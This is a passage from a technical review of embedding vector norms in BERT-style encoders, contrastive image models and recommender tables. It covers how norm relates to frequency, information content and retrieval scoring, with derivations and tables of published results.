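"Once" appears in a much wider range of sentences than "winked". When the vectors for a word's occurrences all have about the same length, dividing the third column by the second gives roughly the average cosine between two of them, which is 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". The length of the averaged vector therefore measures how closely the individual vectors agree in direction.

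In a middle layer of RoBERTa-large, variance trades off almost exactly against the squared length of the average. Regressing the first on the second gives a slope of −1.008 and an $R^2$ of 0.999. In GPT-2, where normalisation does not hold $Q$ steady, the best layer has a slope of about −0.2 and an $R^2$ of about 0.5.

The same identity holds when an encoder averages the different tokens of one text. If the token vectors have similar lengths, the text embedding is longer when they point in more similar directions. Its length can therefore vary much more than that of a single token. Klubička and Kelleher averaged BERT's final-layer vectors and found sentence embeddings with lengths from 7.2 to 13.3. Replacing a noun or verb with one that didn't fit tended to shorten the embedding (a correlation of −0.23), as did swapping two neighbouring words. Sentence length had a weaker correlation with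 embedding length, at −0.10. The misfit words may have made the token vectors point in less similar directions or may have shortened them, and the experiment did not separate these effects. When the directions of the embeddings were randomised so that only the norm was left, a classifier detected swapped words (AUC 0.556) and misfit words (AUC 0.527) only slightly better than chance.

### Do frequent words have shorter vectors?

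The identity explains why two measurements of "the norm of a word in BERT" can relate differently to frequency. In the sixth layer, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found almost no relation between a token's frequency and the mean squared length of its individual occurrences, but frequent tokens had shorter average vectors and larger variance. In their list of 34 tokens, the mean $Q$ is 477 for the ten most frequent and 486 for the ten rarest, while the squared lengths of the averaged vectors are 278 and 364. Frequent tokens appear in more varied contexts, so their vectors cancel more when averaged.

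In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) found the opposite relationship, with more frequent words tending to have longer vectors. They averaged each word's final-layer BERT-base vectors over its contexts and compared the length of the average with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.38 for 997,425 ordinary words and 0.17 for 1,466 stop words (function words such as "the" and "of").

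The tokeniser probably accounts for much of the disagreement. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so BERT splits nearly all of those million words into pieces. Averaging the pieces makes the vector shorter, and rare words tend to have more pieces. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) embedded country names with BERT and found a correlation of −0.92 between vector length and the number of pieces. When they used only the first piece of each name, the correlation was 0.22. Frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of pieces.

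Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured single tokens to avoid this artefact. They found that it faded in deeper layers and thought it had little effect on the final-layer result. But the averaged token vectors were generally shorter for frequent tokens in every layer of the six models they tried, and it is hard to see what other than the artefact would reverse the sign.

Another result from Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues also suggests that the positive correlation is misleading. In a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, the cosine between the word's two vectors was lower for more frequent words (a correlation of −0.30 where the word had the same meaning in both sentences). They attribute this to the greater length of frequent words' vectors, but cosine similarity divides out length, so length cannot be the cause. The vectors of a frequent word must point in more varied directions, which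 should make their average shorter.

An encoder trained specifically for text embeddings also has shorter averages for frequent words. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, built a table of fixed word vectors from GTE-base, a text embedding model derived from BERT. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Run 100 sentences containing each word through the model and average the word's final-layer vectors.
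2. Average the word vectors in each of 100,000 sentences and find the main axes of variation among the results. Subtract the mean sentence vector from the word vectors, drop the first seven axes and keep the next 256 or 512.
3. Adjust the word vectors until the cosines between averaged sentences match those that GTE-base gives for the same sentences.

They then compared vector length with frequency rank for the 10,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a varied collection of English texts. The most common word has rank 1, so a positive correlation means rarer words have longer vectors. Spearman's correlation was 0.39 after the first step, 0.43 after the second and 0.49 after the third.

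Parts of speech differed in the same way. Proper nouns had the longest vectors at every stage. The last two steps sharply reduced the relative length of articles, prepositions and numerals, and left proper nouns and other nouns the longest. Length acts as a weight when vectors are averaged. In the average of (4, 0) and (0, 1), the first vector has four times as much influence on the direction as the second, so shortening the vector for "the" reduces its effect on the sentence. A common heuristic sets these weights by frequency alone, multiplying the vector of a word with probability $p$ by $0.001/(0.001 + p)$. A word that makes up 5% of a text keeps about 2% of its length, while a word that occurs once in a million keeps 99.9%. The training in the third step makes finer distinctions because the lengths it produces can also reflect how much a word affects the meaning of a sentence.

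Weights of this kind also occur inside BERT. In each layer, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the whole text. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of those transformed vectors before weighting. The lengths had a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, or 0.69 without punctuation and special tokens, while the attention weights had almost none (0.06). Frequent words therefore contribute less because their transformed vectors are short. This difference need not show in the length of BERT's output vectors. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) suggests that this length can hardly record a word's importance, because every layer normalisation resets it.

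| Source | What the length belongs to | Relation to frequency | Frequent words have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagiwa and Shimodaira | Single occurrences of a token, BERT-base, layer 6 | Slope near zero | Similar lengths |
| Yamagiwa and Shimodaira | Average over a token's occurrences, same layer | Negative slope | Shorter vectors |
| Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues | Average over a word's occurrences, BERT-base, final layer | 0.38 with log frequency (0.17 for stop words) | Longer vectors |
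| Wada and colleagues | Average over 100 occurrences of a word, GTE-base, final layer | 0.39 with frequency rank | Shorter vectors |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Transformed vectors inside attention, BERT-base, averaged over all attention heads | 0.75 with frequency rank | Shorter vectors |

Later papers sometimes merge these results into a general rule. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), for example, treats it as established that frequent tokens have smaller norms, citing work on both skip-gram vectors and BERT's outputs. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) uses the rule to study how well text embedding models handle numbers. It takes a short vector in the model's input table as a sign that a number was frequent in training, and finds no clear advantage for the supposedly frequent numbers. This result may be weak evidence about frequency, since the input vectors of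 OLMo-1B had nearly uniform lengths early in training.

### Squared norm and information content

Amigó, Ghajari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content*, ask when the squared length of an embedding is proportional to the information content of the text. They define information content as $I(w) = -\log p(w)$, so it depends only on how probable the text is. (The information gain of the skip-gram theorem depends instead on how distinctive a word's neighbours are.) They prove that two conditions are sufficient:

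- *Monotonicity.* Information content is a strictly increasing, differentiable function of the norm.
- *Additivity.* Information content is a sum of separate contributions from the coordinates, $I(w) = \sum_i g_i(w_i)$, with $g_i(0) = 0$.

The first condition lets us write $I(w) = f(\|w\|^2)$. Setting the two expressions equal and differentiating with respect to coordinate $w_i$ gives

$$2 w_i\, f'(\|w\|^2) = g_i'(w_i).$$

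The right-hand side depends only on $w_i$, so $f'$ cannot change when the other coordinates do. Therefore $f'$ is a constant $c$, and $I(w) = c\,\|w\|^2$.

The proof is sound, but its first condition assumes most of what one would want the proof to show. It requires any two texts whose embeddings have equal norms to have equal information content, whatever the embeddings' directions. The second condition only establishes that the relationship involves the square of the norm rather than another power.

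For evidence on additivity, Amigó and colleagues measured how strongly the coordinates correlate with one another across words. They also compared squared norm with information content for the 5,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus:

| Model | How the word's vector is formed | Average correlation between coordinates | Squared norm and information content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | One vector per word | 0.045 | 0.997 |
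| GloVe | One vector per word | 0.053 | 0.989 |
| BERT-base | CLS token | 0.125 | 0.985 |
| ModernBERT-base | Largest value in each coordinate | 0.127 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Joint" rule | 0.064 | 0.971 |

The correlations in the last column are between averages over groups of words. Amigó and colleagues grouped the words into bands of information content (4 to 5, 5 to 6 and so on), averaged information content and squared norm within each band, and correlated the averages. They did this because the correlations between individual words were very low, which they attribute to the Brown Corpus, where some words are rare only by accident. Averaging leaves perhaps ten points and removes nearly all the variation between words of similar frequency. A correlation of 0.985 therefore means that typical squared norm rises steadily as words get rarer, but not that one can infer a word's information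 content from its norm.

The table also shows only the best way of forming a word's vector for each contextual model. BERT's correlation dropped considerably when the vectors of a word's pieces were combined instead of using the CLS token. For ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts longer texts, CLS did worse than the combinations. Llama's correlation stayed above 0.95 with all the combinations. On the second condition, weakly correlated coordinates may still be dependent, and independence would not by itself make their contributions to information content additive.

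### Longer texts

For whole texts, Amigó and colleagues did not estimate probabilities, because long sequences are too rare to count. They assumed instead that each additional word contributes about the same amount of information, an idea that goes back to Shannon, and asked whether squared norm grows in proportion to length. (A study with GPT-2 that they cite found no clear evidence for the assumption.)

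A simple model explains most of what they found. Suppose the token vectors scatter independently around a common mean $m$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of their sum is then $n^2\|m\|^2 + n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the plain average, and dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives what Amigó and colleagues call the scaled average. They also tried rules that add one token at a time, keeping the direction of the sum but choosing the length differently. In the table, $a$ is the longer and $b$ the shorter of the two vectors being combined.

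| Rule | Squared length of the result | Growth with text length |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $n^2\lVert m\rVert^2 + n\sigma^2$ | Faster than linear |
| Plain average | $\lVert m\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n$ | Falls, then levels off |
| Scaled average | $n\lVert m\rVert^2 + \sigma^2$ | Linear |
| Largest value in each coordinate | No simple formula | Slows down |
| "Independent" | $\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2$ | Linear |
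| "Informative" | $\lVert a\rVert^2 + (1 - \cos\theta)\lVert b\rVert^2$ | Linear if overlap between tokens is steady |
| "Joint" | $\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - a \cdot b$ | Can fall |

The measured curves agree with this. Amigó and colleagues embedded 100 news passages of every length from 1 to 2,000 tokens, and the scaled average and the "independent" and "informative" rules all gave straight lines. But the "independent" rule adds up squared lengths by definition, so it would give a straight line for random vectors too. When layer normalisation has given all tokens similar lengths, this rule does little more than count tokens. The scaled average is linear only because the token vectors have a common mean $m$. If $m$ were zero, the squared length of the scaled average would stay constant and that of the plain sum would grow linearly.

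Embeddings taken from a single token behave differently. The squared norm of BERT's CLS vector stops growing after 300 to 400 tokens, possibly because BERT saw few texts longer than 128 tokens in training. For Llama's end-of-text token, growth levels off at around 100 tokens. The squared norm of ModernBERT's CLS vector grows quickly at first and then almost linearly, slowing gradually. Amigó and colleagues rescaled each curve to its own minimum and maximum, so the curves do not show how large these changes are.

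They left out NV-Embed, a more recent embedding model, because it scales every output to length one. Embeddings scaled this way can still reflect the length of the text. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that longer online comments have embeddings closer to the average direction of the whole collection. The correlation between that closeness and the logarithm of comment length was 0.52 for the encoder DeBERTa and 0.60 for the embedding model BGE. With DeBERTa, the average cosine between two random comments was 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. Averaging token vectors can produce this effect by itself, because as a text gets longer, the differences between its tokens cancel and the common mean $m$ makes up more of the result.

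## Why norms carry information even when training ignores them

In skip-gram, the length of a word's vector affects how well the model predicts the word's neighbours, so training adjusts it. Many newer encoders are trained with a cosine loss, which depends only on the angles between embeddings, so doubling an embedding's length does not change the loss. Yet the norms in these encoders still differ from input to input, and inputs that resemble much of the training data tend to have longer embeddings.

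The norms discussed here are those before any final scaling. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen text encoders, ten of which were trained with contrastive objectives and are meant for use with cosine similarity. Several of those ten scale their output to length one, so users see differences in norm only if they take the embedding from before that step.

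### A perpendicular gradient

A typical contrastive method for images is SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping, and trains the network to give the copies embeddings at a small angle to each other and at larger angles to other pictures. Its loss, InfoNCE, has an attracting part and a repelling part. For an embedding $z$ with partner $z_+$ and unrelated embeddings $z_k$, leaving out a constant that sets the sharpness, it is

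$$L = -\cos(z, z_+) + \log \sum_k e^{\cos(z, z_k)}.$$

Take the attraction first. Let $t$ be the partner's direction, a vector of length one, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between $z$ and $t$. The cosine is $z \cdot t / \|z\|$, and the quotient rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_z \cos\varphi = \frac{t}{\|z\|} - \frac{(z \cdot t)\, z}{\|z\|^3} = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\big(t - (t \cdot \hat{z})\,\hat{z}\big).$$

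The bracket is $t$ minus its component along $z$. It is therefore perpendicular to $z$ and has length $\sin\varphi$, so the whole gradient has length $\sin\varphi / \|z\|$. The repelling part is a weighted sum of terms of the same form with the opposite sign, so it is also perpendicular to $z$, and for fixed directions its length is also inversely proportional to $\|z\|$.

The same result follows from geometry. Moving $z$ along its own direction changes no angle, so the gradient has no component in that direction. If $z$ is twice as long, its tip must move twice as far to turn by the same angle, so the gradient is half as large.

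A step of size $\gamma$ along a perpendicular gradient makes a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras gives the new length:

$$\|z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 \sin^2\varphi}{\|z\|^2}.$$

Suppose $z = (2, 0)$, the loss pulls it towards $(0, 1)$, and the step size is 1. The first update is (0, 0.5), so the embedding moves to (2, 0.5), which has length 2.06. Its cosine with the target rises from 0 to 0.24. With the same step size, an embedding that starts at (4, 0) moves to (4, 0.25), and its cosine rises only to 0.06. Doubling the norm cuts the increase in cosine to about a quarter, because the gradient is half as long and each unit of movement turns the vector about half as far.

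In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) give a general derivation of this slowdown. If two partners have equal norm $\rho$ and are no more than 90° apart, one step raises their cosine by less than $2\gamma \sin^2\varphi / \rho^2$. They note that the lengthening had been known since a 2017 paper on face verification.

Growth also slows itself down, since longer vectors receive smaller gradients. If $\sin\varphi$ stayed the same throughout training, the norm after $n$ steps would follow

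$$\|z_n\|^4 \approx \|z_0\|^4 + 2n\gamma^2 \sin^2\varphi.$$

Once the starting length is negligible, a vector that has taken sixteen times as many steps is about twice as long. In practice, the angles shrink as training succeeds, which slows the growth further. If common inputs receive more steps than rare ones, their embeddings should end up longer, even though the loss does not depend on length.

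### When every item has its own vector

The argument assumes that the training step applies directly to the embedding. This is roughly true of many recommender systems, which store one vector for each film or book and adjust it during training. *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval* (Atamaniuk, 2026) proves that an item's vector moves at right angles to itself under three conditions: each item has its own parameters, the loss depends on the item only through cosines, and the optimiser moves those parameters by a positive multiple of the current gradient.

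Plain gradient descent meets the last condition. Momentum doesn't, because it adds in earlier gradients, which were perpendicular to the vector's earlier positions. The Adam optimiser doesn't either, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Atamaniuk checked these cases on a toy dataset of 7 users and 19 items. Every step was perpendicular when the conditions held, but not when one was broken.

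Atamaniuk then trained embedding tables on 32 million film ratings from MovieLens and 35 million interactions with books on Amazon. The correlation between how often an item occurred in training and the norm of its vector was 0.66 for films and 0.63 for books. With a smaller learning rate, the correlations were 0.0055 and 0.0002. Each step was still perpendicular to the vector and so lengthened it, but the total growth was tiny compared with the random differences in initial length. The learning rate can therefore determine whether norm correlates with frequency, even when the loss and data are the same.

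Weight decay, a standard part of training, multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below one at each step. It can affect which vectors are longer, even though it shrinks them all by the same fraction. In *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained recommenders with DirectAU, a loss that depends only on angles. The norms of items followed their popularity closely with moderate weight decay, but only weakly without it.

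Loveland and colleagues trace this to uneven updates. Training proceeds in small batches, and the loss moves only the items in the current batch, while weight decay shrinks the whole table. A rare item therefore shrinks many times between one update and the next. Under the same simplification as before, an item that appears in a share $p$ of the batches settles at the norm where growth and shrinkage balance. With decay strength $\lambda$, that is

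$$\|z\|^4 \approx \frac{p\,\gamma \sin^2\varphi}{2\lambda}.$$

The starting length no longer appears in the formula. Weight decay probably reveals the relationship with popularity because it removes the random initial differences that hid the relationship in Atamaniuk's runs with the small learning rate. The norm still depends on popularity only through its fourth root, so norms vary much less than popularity.

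### When all inputs share one network

An image encoder computes every embedding with the same weights, rather than storing each one in a table. Each training step changes those weights, so the gradients from one input also move the embeddings of other inputs.

The simplest case is a linear encoder, $z = Wx$. One step moves the embedding of an input by the sum of all the inputs' individual steps, each multiplied by the dot product between the two inputs. Take two inputs of length one whose dot product is 0.5. The first has the embedding (2, 0), and the loss pulls it towards (0, 1). The second has the embedding (0, 2), and the loss pulls it towards (−1, 0). On their own, with a step size of 1, they would move by (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Together, each moves by its own step plus half of the other's:

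- The first goes to (1.75, 0.5), and its length falls from 2 to 1.82.
- The second goes to (−0.5, 2.25), and its length rises from 2 to 2.30.

One embedding became shorter even though both gradients were perpendicular to their embeddings. In Atamaniuk's toy experiments with shared weights, only about 20% of the steps were within 10° of a right angle.

Draganov and colleagues also found that embeddings can shrink during training without weight decay in SimSiam, which attracts partners without repelling other images. They attribute this to the shared weights. With a suitable amount of weight decay, average norms fall gradually in both SimCLR and SimSiam. So the rule that every step lengthens the embedding does not hold in a real image encoder, and any link between norm and frequency must lie in the differences between inputs, not in the overall scale.

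A weaker version of the argument may still hold. When training moves the embedding of one input, it tends to move the embeddings of similar inputs in much the same way, so a thousand similar pictures of horses behave a little like one row of an embedding table that receives a thousand updates. Training on other pictures has less of this effect on a picture unlike any of them. This is a heuristic, since the shared movements are not guaranteed to make the embeddings longer.

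An intermediate design gives this explanation some support. Atamaniuk built each item's vector by adding a row of a table to the output of a shared network that processes the item's description. The theorem doesn't cover this design, but each vector still moved almost perpendicular to itself during training. The typical cosine between the vector and its movement was 0.0034 for films and 0.0003 for books, compared with 0.06 for random directions in a space of that size. The correlation between norm and frequency rose during training from about zero to 0.465 for films and 0.404 for books. Atamaniuk then repeated the training while cancelling the change in length that each update of a table row caused, and the correlations fell to 0.199 and 0.148. More than half of the correlation therefore depended on this kind of growth. The vectors of frequent items grew because they had more updates, not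 larger ones, and among the books they grew less per update than those of rarer items.

### Familiar images have longer embeddings

Draganov and colleagues looked for the pattern in fully shared networks, first with artificial data. They chose four random centres on a sphere in 11 dimensions, scattered 1,000 points around each, and mapped the points into 64 dimensions with a random matrix. They then trained a small two-layer network with InfoNCE to bring points of the same class together. Embeddings in crowded regions were longer, and none in the most crowded regions had a norm near the bottom of the range.

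They then made the classes unequal, so that about half of the training points came from the first class, a quarter from the second and so on. The common classes developed larger norms on average than the rare ones. Since the data were artificial and only the frequencies had changed, this is fairly direct evidence that frequency affects norm even when all inputs share weights.

SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on real images from CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter embeddings for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images. They produced much shorter embeddings for images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the shorter embeddings, so the difference can't be explained by one collection having features that give short embeddings in any network.

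Three further comparisons concern how reliable an embedding is:

- *Nearest-neighbour accuracy.* Draganov and colleagues sorted the embeddings into twenty bands by norm and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily from the shortest band to the longest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.
- *Accuracy of human labels.* Several people had labelled each training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their consensus was more often correct for images with longer embeddings.
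- *Agreement between people.* For the CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 people had labelled each one. The longer the embedding, the more their answers agreed.

The norm was related to whether the direction could be trusted. It did not help choose the class, because the nearest-neighbour classifier used cosine similarity, which ignores the norm.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects the network's confidence. A more cautious reading is that it reflects familiarity, or how typical an image is of the training data. A clear side view of a horse looks like many other training images and is easy for both a classifier and a person to label, so the norm could follow typicality alone and still be related to all three measures. Draganov and colleagues leave open what can be proved about how the norm relates to classification accuracy. Their results are also averages over bands, so they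 show a trend but not how well one image's norm predicts whether its label is right.

The layer at which norms are measured also matters. SimCLR and SimSiam apply their losses to the output of a small extra network on top of the main encoder, and Draganov and colleagues measured norms there because that is where the gradient argument applies. People who reuse such an encoder generally discard the extra network and take embeddings from an earlier layer, where the argument does not directly apply to length.

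The norm also affects how training goes. Long embeddings receive small gradients, so the network learns unevenly from different images when the norms vary a lot. Draganov and colleagues tested two remedies. GradScale multiplies each embedding's gradient by its norm, which cancels the division. Cut-initialisation divides all the weights by a constant before training starts, so that the embeddings start out short. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy after 500 passes through the data, with much rarer classes in the unbalanced sets:

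| Method and data | Usual training | Cut-initialisation | GradScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| SimCLR, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| SimCLR, unbalanced CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 89.0% | — |
| SimSiam, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 61.7% | — |

The gains are larger on unbalanced data, as expected if frequent classes develop longer embeddings. GradScale needed a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of its gain. It also failed to converge with SimSiam.

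### Why the sign differs between training objectives

In skip-gram, words with distinctive contexts have long vectors, and those words are often rare. Under a cosine loss, embeddings tend to be long for inputs that training has covered often. Both findings can hold because the norm need not measure the same thing in both cases.

Skip-gram is trained so that its dot products match how often words occur together. A word with unusual neighbours must have some large dot products, and a long vector makes these possible, so the training objective helps determine length. A cosine loss is the same at any length, so an embedding's length depends instead on the number and size of the updates, the weight decay and the starting point.

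The word "the" receives more updates than any other word. Those updates keep its vector short in skip-gram, but each one would make it longer in an embedding table trained by plain gradient descent on a cosine loss.

The path training takes also affects vector length in skip-gram if training stops early. When Oyama and colleagues trained briefly on Wikipedia, rare words ended up with short vectors.

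Contrastive training with the dot product gives yet another rule, because the gradient then has a component along the embedding. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, work it out for a query of norm $r$ compared with candidates that all have norm $R$. If $u_+$ is the query's cosine with the right candidate, $\bar{u}$ the average cosine weighted by the model's current probabilities, and $\tau$ a constant that sets the sharpness, then

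$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{R}{\tau}\,(\bar{u} - u_+).$$

A longer query lowers the loss when the right candidate is closer in angle than average, because it widens that candidate's lead in score, while a shorter query lowers the loss when the right candidate is further away. Here the norm grows with how well the directions already separate right candidates from wrong ones, and frequency has no direct role.

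A loss built from cosines can still depend on the lengths of some vectors. Wada and colleagues fitted word vectors to the cosines between sentence embeddings, each of which was the average of its word vectors. Doubling every word vector would leave the cosines unchanged, but doubling only one would turn the average towards that word. The loss therefore depends on the relative lengths of the word vectors, even though it doesn't depend on the length of the sentence embedding. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, the reverse of the pattern for items in a recommender's table.

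| Training | What mainly determines the length | Which vectors are long |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, many passes (Oyama and colleagues) | Fit to a word's neighbours | Distinctive words, often rare |
| Skip-gram, few passes (Oyama and colleagues) | For rare words, the number of updates | Rare words are short |
| Topic model (Arora and colleagues) | Overall probability of the word | Frequent words |
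| Cosine loss, one vector per item (Atamaniuk; Loveland and colleagues) | Number of updates, learning rate, weight decay | Frequent items, or no clear pattern |
| Cosine loss, shared network (Draganov and colleagues) | Probably similarity to the training data | Familiar images |
| Cosine between averaged sentences (Wada and colleagues) | A word's weight in the sentence | Nouns, especially proper nouns |

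So a large norm is not, in general, a reliable sign of either rarity or frequency. The loss alone is not enough to predict whether norm rises or falls with frequency, because layer normalisation at the end of a text encoder can hold token norms nearly constant whatever the loss, and averaging the token embeddings then introduces new differences in length. A norm that follows familiarity also need not follow informativeness. In CLIP, which also learns from cosines, the norm of an image's embedding before scaling had almost no correlation with information gain.

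A cosine loss does not constrain embedding norms, which complicates translation. Two encoders can learn nearly the same angles from the same data but differ in which inputs have long embeddings, because one was trained with a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay. A map that matches their directions perfectly would then carry over norms that are informative in the first space but have little meaning in the second.

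## When a task gains from the norm

Measured by mutual information, the norm adds almost no information beyond the direction, so deciding whether a task gains from the norm requires a measure that depends on what the decoder can compute.

### Information that a predictor can use

An encrypted message contains all the information in its plain text, but only someone with the key or unlimited computing power can use it. Mutual information has the same value for both versions because it puts no limit on computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative that depends on a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a predictor $f$ assigns to the right answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can reach is

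$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information in $x$, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best predictor in the class that sees nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x).$$

If the class contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require each class to include predictors that ignore their input, so that the improvement is never negative.

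Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to what one input adds to another. They wanted to know what the deeper layers of a language model reveal about a word beyond what its input vector reveals, but the same formula works for the norm $r$ and direction $u$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(r \to y \mid u) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid u) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid u, r).$$

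One can estimate how much a task gains from the norm by training two predictors of the same kind. Both receive the embedding's direction, but one also receives the norm and the other receives a constant in its place. The estimate is the difference between their losses on new data.

Suppose four embeddings, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), are equally likely, and the task is to tell the two long ones from the two short ones. A linear classifier that sees only the directions has a best loss of one bit, the same as guessing, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from (0, 1) and (0, −1). If it also receives the norm as a third coordinate, it can get every answer right and bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the norm adds one bit of usable information. The norm adds nothing for a classifier that can square its inputs, because that classifier can get every answer right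 from the direction $u$ alone by comparing $u_1^2$ with $u_2^2$.

How the predictor receives the norm also matters. If the linear classifier is given the original embeddings instead of the directions, it still has to guess, since no straight line separates those four points either. Leaving embeddings unnormalised therefore doesn't guarantee that a decoder can use their lengths.

These examples train a new predictor for each kind of input, but stitching uses a decoder that is already fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) handles this case by restricting the class of predictors to the fixed decoder, either alone or preceded by one of the permitted maps. The extra usable information in the decoder's own embeddings, compared with the translated ones, is then the loss with stitching minus the loss without it, or zero if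 that difference is negative. A fixed decoder that relies on length cannot learn to ignore it, so removing the norm can harm it even on a task where a retrained decoder would lose nothing.

### Four ways to score a document

Besides cosine similarity and the dot product, Feng and Watanabe tried two scores that remove only one of the norms. QNorm normalises the query and keeps the document's norm, while DNorm does the reverse. Suppose that a query has norm 2, document A has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and document B has norm 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6:

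| Method | Score | Document A | Document B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | $\cos\theta$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| DNorm | $\lVert q\rVert \cos\theta$ | 1.6 | 1.2 | A |
| QNorm | $\lVert d\rVert \cos\theta$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Dot product | $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert \cos\theta$ | 1.6 | 1.8 | B |

Only document norms can change a ranking, because all the scores in one search share the same query, so $\|q\|$ multiplies each of them by the same positive number. DNorm therefore ranks documents exactly as cosine does, and QNorm ranks them exactly as the dot product does.

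Under DNorm, the query's norm cannot change the order of the results, but it still affects training. Feng and Watanabe trained with InfoNCE, multiplying the scores by a constant $\alpha$, the loss scale, before the softmax. DNorm makes the effective loss scale $\alpha\|q\|$, so a query's norm changes how strongly that query affects the weights. With $\alpha = 20$, document A gets a probability of 0.98 against B when the query has norm 1, but only 0.88 when it has norm 0.5.

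### How much retrieval gains

Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned two retrievers derived from BERT, Contriever and RetroMAE, on about 82,000 questions from the search dataset MS MARCO. Contriever had already gone through contrastive training, and RetroMAE had already been trained to reconstruct text. The scores below are NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 100. Of the test sets, only TREC-DL resembles the training data. BEIR covers 14 varied datasets, BRIGHT's questions take reasoning to match with a document, and the multi-hop questions need facts from several documents.

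| Model and benchmark | Cosine | DNorm | QNorm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, TREC-DL | 57.0 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Contriever, multi-hop | 51.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| RetroMAE, TREC-DL | 56.5 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
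| RetroMAE, multi-hop | 50.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 52.9 |

Cosine comes last in seven of the eight rows. The largest relative gain is Contriever's 72% on BRIGHT, from 7.4 to 12.7 with QNorm, although both scores are low. Better retrieval also improved a language model's answers to trivia questions. Given the top five passages, the model matched the reference answer exactly 40.2% of the time with QNorm and 32.3% with cosine.

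A fifth method divided each vector by a power of its norm and learned the power for each side during training, so the degree of normalisation could vary. Both powers started at 0.5. Feng and Watanabe describe them as drifting towards the dot product for Contriever and towards cosine for RetroMAE, but they ended between 0.499 and 0.503 in every model, so in practice the method divided each vector by the square root of its norm. It still did well, with the best TREC-DL scores of any method (58.2 for Contriever and 60.1 for RetroMAE).

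### Effects on training and effects on ranking

DNorm beats cosine in seven of the eight rows even though both rank by direction alone, so any advantage must come from better directions. Feng and Watanabe confirmed this by training with one score and ranking with another. With cosine ranking, the DNorm-trained models beat the cosine-trained ones by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The query norms therefore helped during training, and one could discard them afterwards without making the ranking worse.

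Part of that work may have been to raise the overall scale. Feng and Watanabe used a loss scale of 20 in the main experiments because cosine peaks there, but that is true only on data like the training set. Their runs with other scales show cosine improving considerably on the unfamiliar benchmarks. For Contriever:

| Benchmark | Cosine, scale 20 | Cosine, scale 40 | DNorm, scale 20 | QNorm, scale 20 | QNorm, scale 40 |
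|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR | 40.4 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| BRIGHT | 7.1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
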